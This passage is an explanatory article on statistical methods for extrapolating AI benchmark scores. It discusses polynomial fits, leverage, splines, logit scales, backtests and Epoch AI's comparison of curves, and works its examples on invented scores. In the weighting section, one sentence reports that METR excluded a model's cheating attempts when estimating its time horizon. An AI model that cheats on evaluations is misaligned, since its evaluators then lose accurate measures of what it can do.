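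According to the abstract of *Correlation in Polynomial Regression*, when the dates lie symmetrically around their mean, centring removes the correlation between two powers if their exponents add up to an odd number, but may leave a large correlation if the sum is even. For the invented dates, t and t² are uncorrelated, but the correlation is 0.93 between t and t³ and 0.97 between t² and t⁴. These correlations are why the coefficient of t in the table changes when the cubic term is added, and why the coefficient of t² drops from 0.238 to 0.057 in the degree-4 fit, while the curve itself hardly changes.

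Orthogonal polynomials avoid this problem. They replace the plain powers with combinations that are uncorrelated over the actual dates. For seven evenly spaced dates, the first four are 1, t, t² − 4 and t³ − 7t. Multiplying any two of them together and adding over the seven dates gives zero, so the matrix equation splits into separate ones, and each coefficient is a simple ratio:

b_k = Σ P_k(tᵢ)yᵢ / Σ P_k(tᵢ)²

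P_k is the orthogonal polynomial of degree k. For degree 3 the ratio is −6/216, or −0.0278. The cubic becomes

24.14 + 5.21t + 0.238(t² − 4) − 0.0278(t³ − 7t)

Multiplying out the brackets gives the cubic in the table, where the coefficient of t is 5.21 + 7 × 0.0278 = 5.41. Golden Software's *Orthogonal Polynomial Regression* explains that raising the degree leaves the earlier orthogonal terms unchanged, so a forecaster only has to calculate the new one. The statistics language R builds orthogonal polynomials by default, according to the R Project's *Compute Orthogonal Polynomials*, and supplies plain powers on request. R also rescales the orthogonal polynomials, so its default coefficients are not in points per half-year.

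### Level, speed and acceleration

In the centred quadratic, a₀ (23.19 percent) is the level of the curve at the middle date, and a₁ (5.21 points per half-year) is its speed there. The speed at any other date is a₁ + 2a₂t, so the acceleration is 2a₂, which means the speed rises by 0.48 points per half-year every half-year. According to this fit, progress sped up from 3.8 points per half-year at the first score to 6.6 at the last.

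The uncertainty of a₂ follows from the size of the residuals. The noise variance is estimated by

s² = S/(n − d − 1) = 4.81/4 = 1.20

The divisor is 4 because fitting three coefficients to seven scores leaves four independent pieces of information about the noise. The standard error of a coefficient, the typical error that noise causes in it, is the square root of s² times the matching diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹. For a₂ that entry is 1/84, so the standard error is 0.120. With so little information about the noise, a 95 percent interval has to extend 2.78 standard errors to either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 in a large sample. The interval for a₂ runs from −0.09 to 0.57.

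The interval includes zero, so the seven scores are compatible with no acceleration, but also with a good deal of it. If we hold the speed at the middle date at 5.21, the two ends of the interval imply a speed at the last score of 4.6 or 8.6 points per half-year. More data would narrow the range. Rust (2001), in *Fitting Nature's Basic Functions Part II*, applied the same kind of interval to polynomial fits of global average temperature, but he had a value for every year from 1865 to 1999.

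A cubic makes even the speed, the coefficient of t, hard to estimate. Its standard error is 0.21 in the quadratic and 0.64 in the cubic, because t and t³ rise and fall together and their effects are hard to separate. Gavin (2026) shows the same effect with 40 simulated measurements in *Fitting Models to Data*. In his degree-4 fit, the linear term was −0.005 with a standard error of 0.144. When he removed that term, the standard error of the cubic coefficient fell from 0.210 to 0.083, and R² stayed at 0.945. Removing it was harmless because the simulated curve had no linear term near zero. Someone forecasting AI scores doesn't know the true curve, so they can't justify dropping the linear term in this way.

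### What the standard errors assume

These standard errors are valid if the polynomial has the right form and the errors are independent with equal variance. With only a few scores, the interval also relies on the errors being roughly normal. AI score series violate all of these assumptions to some degree.

Every polynomial except a constant eventually leaves the range from 0 to 100, so no polynomial can have exactly the right form for a percentage score over the whole life of a test. A time horizon has no such ceiling, but its scale can still be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to relate a task's difficulty to its length. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes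 to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on a logarithmic chart. Someone who fits a quadratic across that stretch could mistake the easier part for a burst of progress. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth.

The independence assumption fails in several places. METR's original method treats every run of every task as independent when it estimates a horizon. Nguyen and Fithian call this "certainly wrong", but add that the estimated success curves may still be right. METR partly compensates by giving less weight to large families of similar tasks. The horizons used to fit a trend also share errors because they are estimated from the same tasks. If the two-hour tasks happen to be easier than their length suggests, every model whose horizon is near two hours looks too strong, and the trend gets a bump that resembles curvature. Successive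 models from one company also share training methods, so if one release is ahead of the trend, the next may well be too.

Errors that persist in this way make the reported intervals too narrow. Suppose the errors in neighbouring invented scores had a correlation of one half, halving with each further step. The fitted curve would follow part of the error, so the residuals would understate the noise. To reflect the actual uncertainty, the interval for the line's slope would need to be about 1.6 times as wide, and the interval for a₂ about 1.4 times as wide. Seven residuals are far too few to tell whether such a correlation exists.

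Adding more benchmarks doesn't necessarily help, because their results can be correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, models that beat the trend on one benchmark tended to beat it on the others, with an average correlation of 0.71 between the residuals on five benchmarks. Five upward bends in the same year may therefore come from the same few strong models. *Leveraging Multi-Model Land-Use Emissions Reveals a Rising Airborne Fraction of Atmospheric CO2* (2026) faces a similar problem in climate research, where 69 versions of one series are about 98 percent correlated and treating them as independent would overstate the information they carry. The paper uses standard errors that allow for persistent and unequal errors, but such corrections need far more than seven observations to work well.

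### Weighting scores by their measurement error

The assumption of equal variance fails because some scores are more precise than others. If a test has n independent tasks and a model solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). On a hypothetical test with 100 tasks, the standard error is 3.0 percentage points for a score of 10 percent and 4.9 points for a score of 41 percent. This formula can understate the error when tasks are similar. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that standard errors that account for groups of related questions can be more than three times as large as the simple ones.

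The invented scores all lie within 1.4 points of the quadratic, which would be surprisingly close for a test with only 100 tasks. But if the seven models took the same tasks, most of the luck in the choice of tasks would be common to all of them. That luck could shift the whole curve up or down without appearing in the residuals or the standard errors calculated from them.

Weighted least squares gives precise scores more influence. It minimises Σ(rᵢ/σᵢ)², where rᵢ is the residual of score i and σᵢ its standard error, so a score with twice the standard error gets a quarter of the weight. NumPy squares the weight along with the residual, so the user has to enter 1/σᵢ. Entering 1/σᵢ² would exaggerate the differences in weight between scores.

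Weighting the invented scores with the 100-task formula lowers the slope of the line from 5.21 to 5.09 points per half-year. The newest score gets little more than a third of the oldest one's weight because it is closer to 50 percent. This is a drawback for a forecast, which depends most on recent progress. The formula also gives a model that fails or passes every task a standard error of zero, and hence an infinite weight. The usual justification for the formula is the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against error bars based on that theorem for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

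Scores depart from a trend not only because of measurement error but also because some models really are better than others of the same date. If τ is the typical size of those real differences, the appropriate weight is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²). With a τ of 5 points, the newest invented score would have about 70 percent of the oldest one's weight instead of 37 percent. However, a forecaster has to estimate τ from the same few residuals, and a large τ makes the fit nearly the same as ordinary least squares.

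For time horizons, the weights can depend heavily on a scoring decision. When METR left out GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts instead of counting them as failures, the model's estimated horizon rose more than sixfold, and the interval around it became about 3.3 times as long on a logarithmic scale. If measurement error alone set the weights, that choice would cut the model's weight to about a tenth.

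## Why high-degree polynomials fail beyond the data

Between the first and last of the seven invented scores, the fitted polynomials of degree 1 to 4 differ by at most 1.5 points. Two years after the last score, at t = 7, the straight line predicts 60.6 percent and the degree-4 curve predicts 100.0. The curves separate for several reasons, and a forecaster who guards against one can still make errors because of another.

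### The highest power takes over

Any polynomial can be rewritten with its highest power in front:

p(t) = a_d t^d · [1 + a_{d−1}/(a_d t) + … + a₀/(a_d t^d)]

As t grows, every term in the bracket except the 1 shrinks towards zero. Far from the data, the curve therefore behaves like a_d t^d, rising to infinity if a_d is positive and falling to minus infinity if a_d is negative, regardless of the trend in the scores.

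A straight line has this fault too, but it takes longer to show. The line through the invented scores passes 100 percent almost six years after the last score. Higher powers dominate much sooner. In the degree-4 curve, the fourth-power term contributes 1.5 points at the last score and 45 points two years later, because t has grown from 3 to 7 and (7/3)⁴ is about 30. Its coefficient is 0.019 with a standard error of 0.070, so even the sign of the term that matters most to the forecast is uncertain.

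### How noise grows outside the data

The fitted coefficients contain some of the noise in the scores. If the true curve is a polynomial of the chosen degree, so that y = Xa + ε, the least-squares solution works out as

â = a + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε

Let x be the column of powers 1, t, …, t^d at the date of the forecast. The fitted value there is xᵀâ, and its error is xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε. With independent errors of variance σ², the variance of this error is

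σ² · h(t), where h(t) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

The factor h(t) is the leverage. A future score also has noise of its own, which adds another σ². Replacing the unknown σ² with its estimate s² gives the variance of a prediction:

s²(1 + h(t))

Orthogonal polynomials make the leverage easy to calculate, since each degree adds one term, P_k(t)² divided by the sum of P_k(tᵢ)² over the seven dates. At t = 7 the sum begins

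h(7) = 1/7 + 7²/28 + 45²/84 + 294²/216 + …

No term is negative, so raising the degree can never reduce the leverage. The fourth-degree term alone adds more than 8,300.

| Degree | Prediction at t = 7 (percent) | Leverage | Half-width of 95 percent prediction interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.6 | 1.9 | 6 |
| 2 | 71.4 | 26 | 16 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 426 | 82 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 8,762 | 603 |

The half-width of the straight line's 95 percent interval is s (1.38 points) times √2.89 times 2.57, the number of standard errors required with five residual degrees of freedom. A degree-4 fit leaves only two degrees of freedom, which raises the last multiplier to 4.30, but most of the growth in the interval's width comes from the leverage. The cubic's interval runs from −19 to 145 percent, so it includes every possible score.

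How far past the data a polynomial is projected matters as much as its degree. Half a year after the last score, the cubic's leverage is 8.4, and it rises about fiftyfold over the next year and a half. At the observed dates, leverage can't exceed 1 for any degree, so a high-degree curve can look trustworthy on a chart that stops at the newest model.

The straight line's interval, about 55 to 67 percent, accounts for noise but assumes that the true trend is straight. If the trend bends, the line's prediction could be off by more than 6 points. The quadratic, for example, predicts 71.4 percent, which is outside the interval.

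Economists found the same problem at the edge of their data, without extrapolating. In a regression discontinuity design, a researcher estimates the effect of a rule by comparing cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as pupils who narrowly passed or failed a test. The researcher usually fits a curve on each side and measures the jump at the cutoff, where each curve has data on only one side. *Why High-Order Polynomials Should Not Be Used in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Gelman and Imbens, 2019) identifies three problems with high-degree polynomials: the estimates are noisy, they change with the degree, and the confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should.

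*Stable Adjustments in Regression Discontinuity* (Gelman and Imbens, 2025) reports that fitting high-degree polynomials produced many implausible results that were statistically significant but could be explained by chance. The practice had seemed cautious because a flexible curve assumes less than a straight line. The paper was a reply to a critic, Albada, who had shown that the problem can also arise with linear and quadratic fits to the data near the cutoff. Gelman and Imbens agreed, and accepted that it isn't restricted to polynomials. Using a low degree reduces the noise in an estimate at the edge of the data but doesn't ensure that the estimate is correct.

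### A perfect fit is no protection

A degree-6 polynomial has seven coefficients, enough to pass through all seven invented scores exactly. Its R² is 1. Half a year after the last score, at t = 4, it predicts 171 percent. For evenly spaced dates, the next value of such a curve is a fixed combination of the scores:

p(4) = 7·41 − 21·34 + 35·30 − 35·22 + 21·19 − 7·13 + 10 = 171

The weights add up to 1, but they are large and alternate in sign. If the middle model had scored 23 instead of 22, the forecast would have dropped from 171 to 136 percent. The squares of the weights add up to the leverage, 3,431, so independent noise of one point in each score becomes an error of about 59 points in the fitted value. After two years the curve reaches 8,023 percent.

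The fit also cannot reveal this problem. All the residuals are zero, and no degrees of freedom remain to estimate the noise, so the formula for s² becomes zero divided by zero.

The same curve also gives implausible values between the scores, mainly near the ends of the series. It dips to 8.0 halfway between the first two scores, 10 and 13. It is at 33.8 halfway between the last two, 34 and 41, which is below both. Its values in the middle of the series look reasonable.

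Behaviour of this kind near the ends has a famous counterpart in numerical analysis, Runge's phenomenon. In 1901 the German mathematician Carl Runge studied polynomials that pass exactly through evenly spaced values of a known function. His standard example is

f(x) = 1/(1 + 25x²), for x from −1 to 1

On one smooth bell-shaped curve that never exceeds 1, a polynomial through 11 evenly spaced points is off by as much as 1.9, and a polynomial through 21 points by about 60. The largest errors fall between the points near the two ends of the interval. Noise doesn't cause these errors, because every value is exact. More data make the result worse, since each extra point raises the polynomial's degree by one.

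Runge's phenomenon is an error of interpolation, although it is often cited as the reason not to extrapolate polynomials. It occurs inside the interval that the data cover, and it depends on the function and on the points being evenly spaced. With Chebyshev points, which cluster towards the ends of the interval, the error for Runge's function shrinks as the degree rises. A least-squares fit of much lower degree than the number of points also avoids the problem. Neither remedy stops the highest-power term from dominating outside the interval, and forecasters can't arrange their data at Chebyshev points because they don't control when companies release models.

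### When the curve turns around

A curve of degree 2 or more can also change direction. The cubic fitted to the invented scores has a small negative coefficient on t³, −0.0278. It rises more and more slowly, peaks at 74.6 percent about 50 months after the last score, and then falls, reaching zero about four and a half years after the peak. Taken literally, this curve implies that AI models will never cross the upper threshold of 80 percent.

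The seven scores rise throughout, and if anything the rise speeds up, so they give no sign of a peak. If the last model had scored 42 instead of 41, the coefficient of t³ would have been exactly zero, and the curve would have passed 80 percent a little over two years after the last score. With a score of 43, the coefficient would have been positive, and the curve would have risen without limit.

The White House published a curve that turned in this way during the COVID-19 pandemic. On 5 May 2020, its Council of Economic Advisers tweeted a chart of daily US deaths with a steeply falling line marked "cubic fit". The Washington Post, quoted in Mediaite's *FLASHBACK* (2020), attributed the model to Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, and reported that it showed deaths essentially reaching zero by 15 May.

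Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, gave a reconstructed formula for the line in StatsChat's *Prediction is hard* (2020). With D as the day of the year, it is

ln(deaths + 0.5) = −0.0000393D³ + 0.00804D² − 0.329D − 0.865

This curve peaks around 20 April. It gives about 70 deaths for 15 May and fewer than one a day by the end of the month. The actual number on 15 May was 1,491, according to the Washington Post data used in Just the Social Facts' *What were they thinking* (2020). Extended backwards, the formula gives around 30 million deaths for 1 December 2019. As Lumley points out, the fitting process does not take the direction of time into account, so there is little more reason to trust the curve forwards than backwards.

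Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove the problem. The cubic describes the logarithm of deaths, so it can't predict a negative number of deaths, but its highest power still takes the logarithm to minus infinity and deaths to zero. A cubic fitted to the logarithm of a time horizon could make the predicted horizon fall towards zero in the same way. Three-Toed Sloth's *How Not to Fit a Trend* (2020), a post with code that refits the curve and extends it to August, anticipates and rejects a student's defence that the cubic uses logarithms.

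People disagree about whether this counts as a failed forecast. The tweet presented the curve as a way to visualise irregular data. According to Fund's course notes, *Predicting the course of COVID with a “cubic model”*, the Council later described it as "just a canned function in Excel", never meant as a projection, and another member of the administration said it had changed no policy. Smoothing past data is a legitimate use of a polynomial, but the line on the chart continued past the last observation, and that part was a prediction regardless of how its makers described it.

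The cubic wasn't a particularly good smoother either. When Just the Social Facts added a fourth power to a similar cubic, the new coefficient was 5.9 times its standard error, and the curve fitted better and declined more slowly after the peak. The post extends this curve to 15 May as well, and gives the result as the reason not to use polynomial regressions for prediction. A statistically significant term can improve the fit within the data and still be useless outside them.

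The chart's other lines came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research institute at the University of Washington. They were based on knowledge of what epidemics look like, which made a good forecast possible but didn't guarantee one. IHME's 4 May projection put deaths in mid-May at about 1,500 a day, which was almost exactly right. But its 27 March projection had put them at about 500 a day, and its 5 April projection at 150 to 200.

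Similar polynomials appeared elsewhere that spring. In Israel, according to Fund, a professor used a degree-6 polynomial to support his claim that cases would reach zero in May. In India, Times Now News published forecasts from a quadratic and a cubic, with claimed accuracies of over 94 and 98 percent. All of these forecasts were very wrong, although the curves had appeared to fit the data well.

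### How far ahead the mathematics allows

*Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (Demanet and Townsend, 2016) shows when polynomial extrapolation can succeed. It considers a smooth function measured, with small errors, at evenly spaced points between −1 and 1, and examines how well any method can estimate the function at a point x beyond 1. On this scale, the dates of the invented scores run from −1 to 1, and the date t = 7 becomes x = 7/3.

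The answer depends on a number ρ, which describes how smooth the function is. A function such as Runge's is harmless for every ordinary value of x but becomes infinite at certain complex numbers. The closer these points are to the data, the smaller ρ is. More exactly, the function must have a smooth, bounded extension inside an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1, and ρ is the sum of the ellipse's two half-axes. Extrapolation can then work only for

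x < (ρ + 1/ρ)/2

which is where the ellipse crosses the ordinary number line. Accuracy fades to nothing as x approaches this limit.

Suppose that ability on the invented test follows the S-shaped logistic curve through the first and last scores, 10 and 41 percent. This curve becomes infinite at complex dates, which gives a ρ of about 7.5 and puts the limit at t = 11.4, a little over four years after the last score. Beyond that limit, raising the polynomial's degree would not bring the forecast closer to the truth, even if the scores contained no noise.

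Within the limit, noise is the main obstacle. The part of the error that comes from the polynomial's lack of flexibility shrinks as the degree M rises, but the part that comes from noise grows roughly as

(x + √(x² − 1))^M

At t = 7 the quantity in brackets is 4.4, so each added degree multiplies the effect of noise by about 4.4. The typical size of an error, measured by the square root of the leverage in the table, grows by similar factors of 3.7, 4.0 and 4.5 from one degree to the next.

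The best degree balances the two parts of the error. Even with that degree, more precise measurements help surprisingly little. Demanet and Townsend show that, with enough measurements, the error shrinks only as a fractional power of the noise. For the logistic example at t = 7, the power is about 0.26, so cutting the noise to a tenth would not quite halve the error bound.

More scores help only if the degree stays low. Demanet and Townsend require a degree of at most ½√N to keep a fit to N + 1 evenly spaced measurements stable. Seven scores therefore allow only a straight line. A quadratic needs 17 scores and a cubic needs 37, which would take 18 years to collect at two a year. Demanet and Townsend add that the rule is stricter than necessary and that fits with degrees up to 2√N behave similarly, which would allow degree 4 for seven scores. But the rule keeps the fit stable only inside the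 interval the scores cover. Outside it, at t = 7, each added degree requires about 20 times as many scores over the same three years to offset the extra noise, assuming the errors are random and independent.

*Entire* functions, which include the exponential, are an even smoother class, with no complex points where they become infinite. *Stable soft extrapolation of entire functions* (2018) shows that extrapolation can reach arbitrarily far for these functions, but only if the noise is small enough. An S-shaped curve is not an entire function, and seven benchmark scores are nowhere near that precise.

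Demanet and Townsend prove that, with enough measurements, no method can in general extrapolate better than least squares. They construct a function that stays within the noise level of zero across the range of the data, then departs from zero outside that range as fast as their error bound permits. The same measurements could come from this function or from the zero function, so no method can extrapolate both correctly. This applies to every method that uses those measurements, including piecewise polynomials. However, it is a worst-case result that assumes only the function's smoothness and size are known. A forecaster who knows that progress follows a particular kind of curve can do better, but would need to learn that from something other than the scores.

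### Splines and penalties

Many statisticians would point out that there are alternatives to fitting a raw high-degree polynomial. A spline joins several low-degree polynomials smoothly at chosen dates. Regularisation keeps the high degree but adds a penalty for large coefficients or sharp bends to the sum of squares. Both methods reduce swings in the curve within the range of the data. Beyond that range, the forecast depends on a rule or penalty that the data did little to determine.

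Cubic splines need a rule for the ends of the data. A natural spline has no curvature at the last score and can continue from there as a straight line. A *not-a-knot* spline, a common default in software, uses a single cubic for the last two pieces, and the software can extend that cubic. When both splines are drawn through the seven invented scores, they are never more than 0.8 points apart between the first and last scores, but at t = 7 the natural spline gives 74 percent and the not-a-knot spline gives 354 percent.

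The natural spline's boundary rule makes it straight beyond the data, and its projection looks sensible because a straight line seldom gives a wild value two years ahead. But its slope of 8.2 points per half-year comes largely from the last few scores, and is well above the 5.2 of the straight line fitted to all seven. A restricted cubic spline is also made straight beyond its outermost joins. When a researcher asked about such splines for discontinuity designs, Gelman replied in *In which we answer some questions about regression discontinuity designs* (2023) that he would not really trust any estimate that jumps around a lot. If a smooth curve doesn't fit, he would rather narrow the range of data than use a more flexible curve.

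Penalties raise the same difficulty in a less visible form. Take the degree-6 polynomial again and write it in orthogonal polynomials, scaled so that their squares add up to 1 over the seven dates. Then minimise

S + λ(c₂² + c₃² + c₄² + c₅² + c₆²)

where c_k is the coefficient of degree k and λ is the strength of the penalty. The level and slope go unpenalised. The solution divides every other coefficient by 1 + λ, so the curve moves from the exact fit towards the straight line as λ grows.

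| Penalty λ | Largest departure from the straight line at the seven dates (points) | Prediction at t = 7 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 8,023 |
| 99 | 0.02 | 140 |
| 999 | 0.002 | 69 |
| No limit | 0 | 60.6 |

With λ at 99, the curve is within 0.02 points of the straight line at every observed date, but two years after the last one it is almost 80 points above the line. No realistic test could detect a difference of 0.02 points, so the scores give no basis for choosing between λ = 99 and λ = 999. The forecast also depends on the form of the penalty. This one pulls the curve towards a straight line, but if it also applied to the slope, a strong penalty would pull the forecast towards 24 percent, the average of the past scores.

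In a comment under *In which we answer some questions about regression discontinuity designs*, a reader makes a better case for regularisation. The reader recommends Chebyshev polynomials, a family suited to a fixed interval, on an interval long enough to include any dates the user might want to extrapolate to. The user then adds a Bayesian prior, which describes the curves considered plausible before seeing the data. The prior can apply to the whole curve, for instance by making strong curvature unlikely or by keeping the curve above some value in a given region.

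For a test score, such a prior could exclude 171 percent, make a sudden collapse improbable, and produce an interval that widens sensibly with time. Another commenter objected that arbitrary assumptions cannot replace good theory and carefully collected data. But any forecast beyond the data needs some assumption, and expressing it as a prior at least lets others read and dispute it. A prior that allows only gentle bends, however, will produce a forecast with only gentle bends, whether or not AI progress continues that way. If two forecasters choose different priors, seven scores will do little to reduce the difference between their forecasts for t = 7.

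## Choosing the scale, the degree and the kind of curve

A forecaster who chooses a straight line must also choose the scale on which to fit it. A line fitted to the invented percentages reaches 60 percent 23 months after the last score, while a line fitted to the same scores on a logit scale reaches that score after 14 months. This nine-month gap is larger than the uncertainty from noise in the straight-line forecast. Two years ahead, the prediction interval for the line fitted to percentages extends 6 points either way, or about seven months of progress at 5.2 points per half-year.

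### A line on one scale is a curve on another

For a score p, written as a fraction, the logit is

logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of solving a task. A score of 50 percent has a logit of 0, 60 percent has 0.41 and 80 percent has 1.39. As a score approaches 100 percent, its logit grows without limit, and as it approaches 0, the logit falls without limit. A straight line in logits can therefore run on forever without predicting an impossible score. For the invented scores, least squares gives

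logit(score) = −1.24 + 0.306t

On the logit line, the odds rise by a factor of e^0.306, or 1.36, every half-year. In percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50 percent. All seven scores lie below 50 percent, where the curve bends upwards, so steady progress in logits looks like acceleration in percentages. Two years after the last score, the logit line gives 71.2 percent, almost the same as the quadratic's 71.4, and it uses one coefficient fewer. At higher scores the two projections diverge, because the S-shaped curve flattens towards 100 percent while the quadratic keeps getting steeper.

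The table also includes a line through the logarithms of the scores. Its fitted values are converted back to percentages, so the residuals in every row are in percentage points.

| Scale for the straight line | Sum of squared residuals | Months from last score to 60 percent | Months from last score to 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 9.6 | 23 | 46 |
| Logit | 7.6 | 14 | 33 |
| Logarithm | 20.8 | 8 | 15 |

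The logarithm is the wrong scale because it has no upper limit, so the fitted line passes 100 percent 21 months after the last score. It also fits worst. It is hard to choose between the other two scales from these scores. Their fitted curves stay within 2.3 points of each other from the first score to the last, and a difference of 2 between their sums of squares means little with only seven scores.

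There is a better reason to prefer logits, which comes from how tests work. Taking the logit of both sides of the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with C for a model's capability and D for a benchmark's difficulty, gives

logit(score) = α(C − D)

If capability rises at a steady rate, so does the logit of the score on any single benchmark. Fitting a straight line to the logits therefore involves the same assumption as fitting one to the index.

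The logit scale causes problems for scores near 0 or 100 percent. A score of exactly 0 or 100 percent has no logit, and small differences near either extreme become large. On a test with 100 tasks, a rise from one solved task to two adds about as much in logits as a rise from 41 to 58, so one lucky guess by an early model can change the slope of the fitted line.

The true ceiling may also be lower than 100 percent. Suppose a tenth of the tasks in the invented test are faulty, so that no model can score above 90 percent. The appropriate scale is then ln(p/(90 − p)), with p in percent. On this scale, the line reaches 60 percent in 16 months instead of 14, and 80 percent in 42 months instead of 33. Because all seven scores are far below 90 percent, the forecaster can't detect the ceiling from them and has to check the test itself for faulty tasks.

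A logarithmic scale suits quantities that have no ceiling and grow by multiplication, such as METR's time horizon. An index suits a series that runs longer than any single test stays useful, because its maintainers can add harder benchmarks as the old ones saturate. But safety policies rarely state thresholds in index points, so forecasters first have to convert the threshold to index points, which adds another source of error.

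Critics object that capability has no natural unit, so nobody can say whether progress is really linear, exponential or something else. In METR's series, for example, the measured horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. That one release added more hours than all previous progress since GPT-2, but only a little over one doubling to the 13 or so that came before. The Epoch Capabilities Index has the same problem, because the logistic function in its formula determines how far apart two scores are, and a different S-shaped function would space the models differently.

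The objection is serious for anyone who claims that AI itself is accelerating. It matters less for predicting a crossing date, because 60 percent and 0.41 logits are the same threshold. The forecaster needs only a scale on which past scores are easy to extrapolate, and can compare scales by checking how well curves fitted to earlier scores on each one would have predicted later scores.

### Tools for choosing the degree

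The Akaike information criterion, or AIC, offsets the closer fit of higher degrees with a charge for each parameter:

AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2k

Here n is the number of scores, S the sum of squared residuals and k the number of fitted parameters, including the noise variance, so a straight line has k = 3. A lower AIC is better, and only differences between curves fitted to the same data mean anything. The criterion estimates how well a curve would predict new scores from the same period, but its derivation assumes many observations. For short series, statisticians add a correction:

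AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

A backtest is a more direct check, in which the forecaster hides the most recent scores, fits each curve to the rest and measures how far the curve's predictions miss the hidden scores. The last column of the table gives each curve's root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss, when it is fitted to the first five invented scores and used to predict the last two, 34 and 41.

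| Degree | AIC | AICc | Backtest error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 16.2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 67.1 | 9.9 |

By plain AIC, the quadratic is the best of the three. Its evidence ratio over the straight line, which is the exponential of half the difference in AIC, is about 4. The small-sample correction reverses the result, giving a ratio of nearly 100 in favour of the straight line. The correction is undefined for degree 4, because it divides by n − k − 1, which is then 0. Such a large change in the result suggests that seven scores are too few to choose a degree by fit.

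The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter with ln n, where n is the number of data points. This penalty is usually larger than AIC's, but for the seven points in this series it is slightly smaller, at 1.95. BIC also selects the quadratic.

The backtest gives the same result as the corrected criterion and is more relevant to an extrapolation, because it tests predictions beyond the fitted dates. But it rests on only two scores. An expanding-window backtest gets more predictions from the same series. The forecaster fits the first four scores and predicts the fifth, then fits the first five and predicts the sixth, and so on. For the invented data, the straight line misses by 3.5, 0.5 and 2.3 points and the quadratic by 3.5, 3.0 and 0.1. Their root mean square errors are close, at 2.4 and 2.7. All three of the straight line's predictions are too low, as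 one would expect if progress is speeding up slightly. The backtest does clearly rule out the cubic, which has an error of 8.9.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found a similar advantage for simpler curves at an earlier stage, where METR estimates each model's horizon from the tasks the model solved. It compared about a dozen ways of relating success to task length, including splines, rolling averages and several S-shaped curves. For each model, it left out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicted the results on that family. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with one slope shared by all models, apparently because the separate slopes in METR's standard method added more noise than information.

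### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI ran the most thorough published comparison of fitted curves in April 2026, to find out whether AI progress had accelerated. The four measures it used were its own Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight curves to each measure by ordinary least squares, with time t in years from the first observation.

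| Curve | Form | Can progress slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | No |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and others | Yes |
| Piecewise line | one line, or a line with one break if BIC favours it | Yes |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t), with c at least 0 | No |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct², with c at least 0 | No |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | No |
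| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct), with c above 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | No |

Reasoning models are models trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at date t₀. METR's series is already in logarithms, so the exponential curve implies doubly exponential growth in the horizon itself.

The limit on c stops the quadratic from peaking and then falling, which a record of the best models so far can't do. If a downward bend would fit the data better, the restricted quadratic becomes a straight line. As a result, most of the curves in the study can represent acceleration but not a slowdown, which could show up only in the two curves made of separate lines.

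Epoch AI compared the curves with an expanding-window backtest. It started with enough data to give each curve at least four or five points, predicted all later results, then added one observation and repeated. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for METR's series, June 2024 for the Capabilities Index, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI calculated errors for the next model alone and for all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose six months as the main test in advance so that it could not later pick the range with the neatest answer.

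The pair of separate lines did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single line did best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also points out that the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect.

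Epoch AI tested how much its ranking of the curves depended on individual results by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the data in the daily versions, and ranking the curves again. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these trials. On each measure that showed acceleration, several of the accelerating curves did well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not pin down a precise growth rate. This is an important limitation for predicting when models will cross a threshold, because curves that fit past scores similarly well can give quite different forecasts.

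A six-month test is also short compared with most threshold forecasts, so it reveals little of the error a curve may make over a longer period. Six months after the last invented score, the straight line in percentages, the quadratic and the logit line predict 45, 48 and 50 percent. Two years after it, the straight line is more than 10 points below the other two.

The winning split also benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI knew which models were a new kind and that the difference mattered. Someone fitting the series in mid-2024 could not have drawn a line for reasoning models, because none had been released. The split is therefore good evidence that something changed, but weaker evidence that forecasters could have predicted it.

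The study's three accelerating measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes them convenient for reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards correct results. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Projecting a threshold for a skill such as persuasion or laboratory work therefore requires a separate series of scores for that skill.

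### Where to put a break

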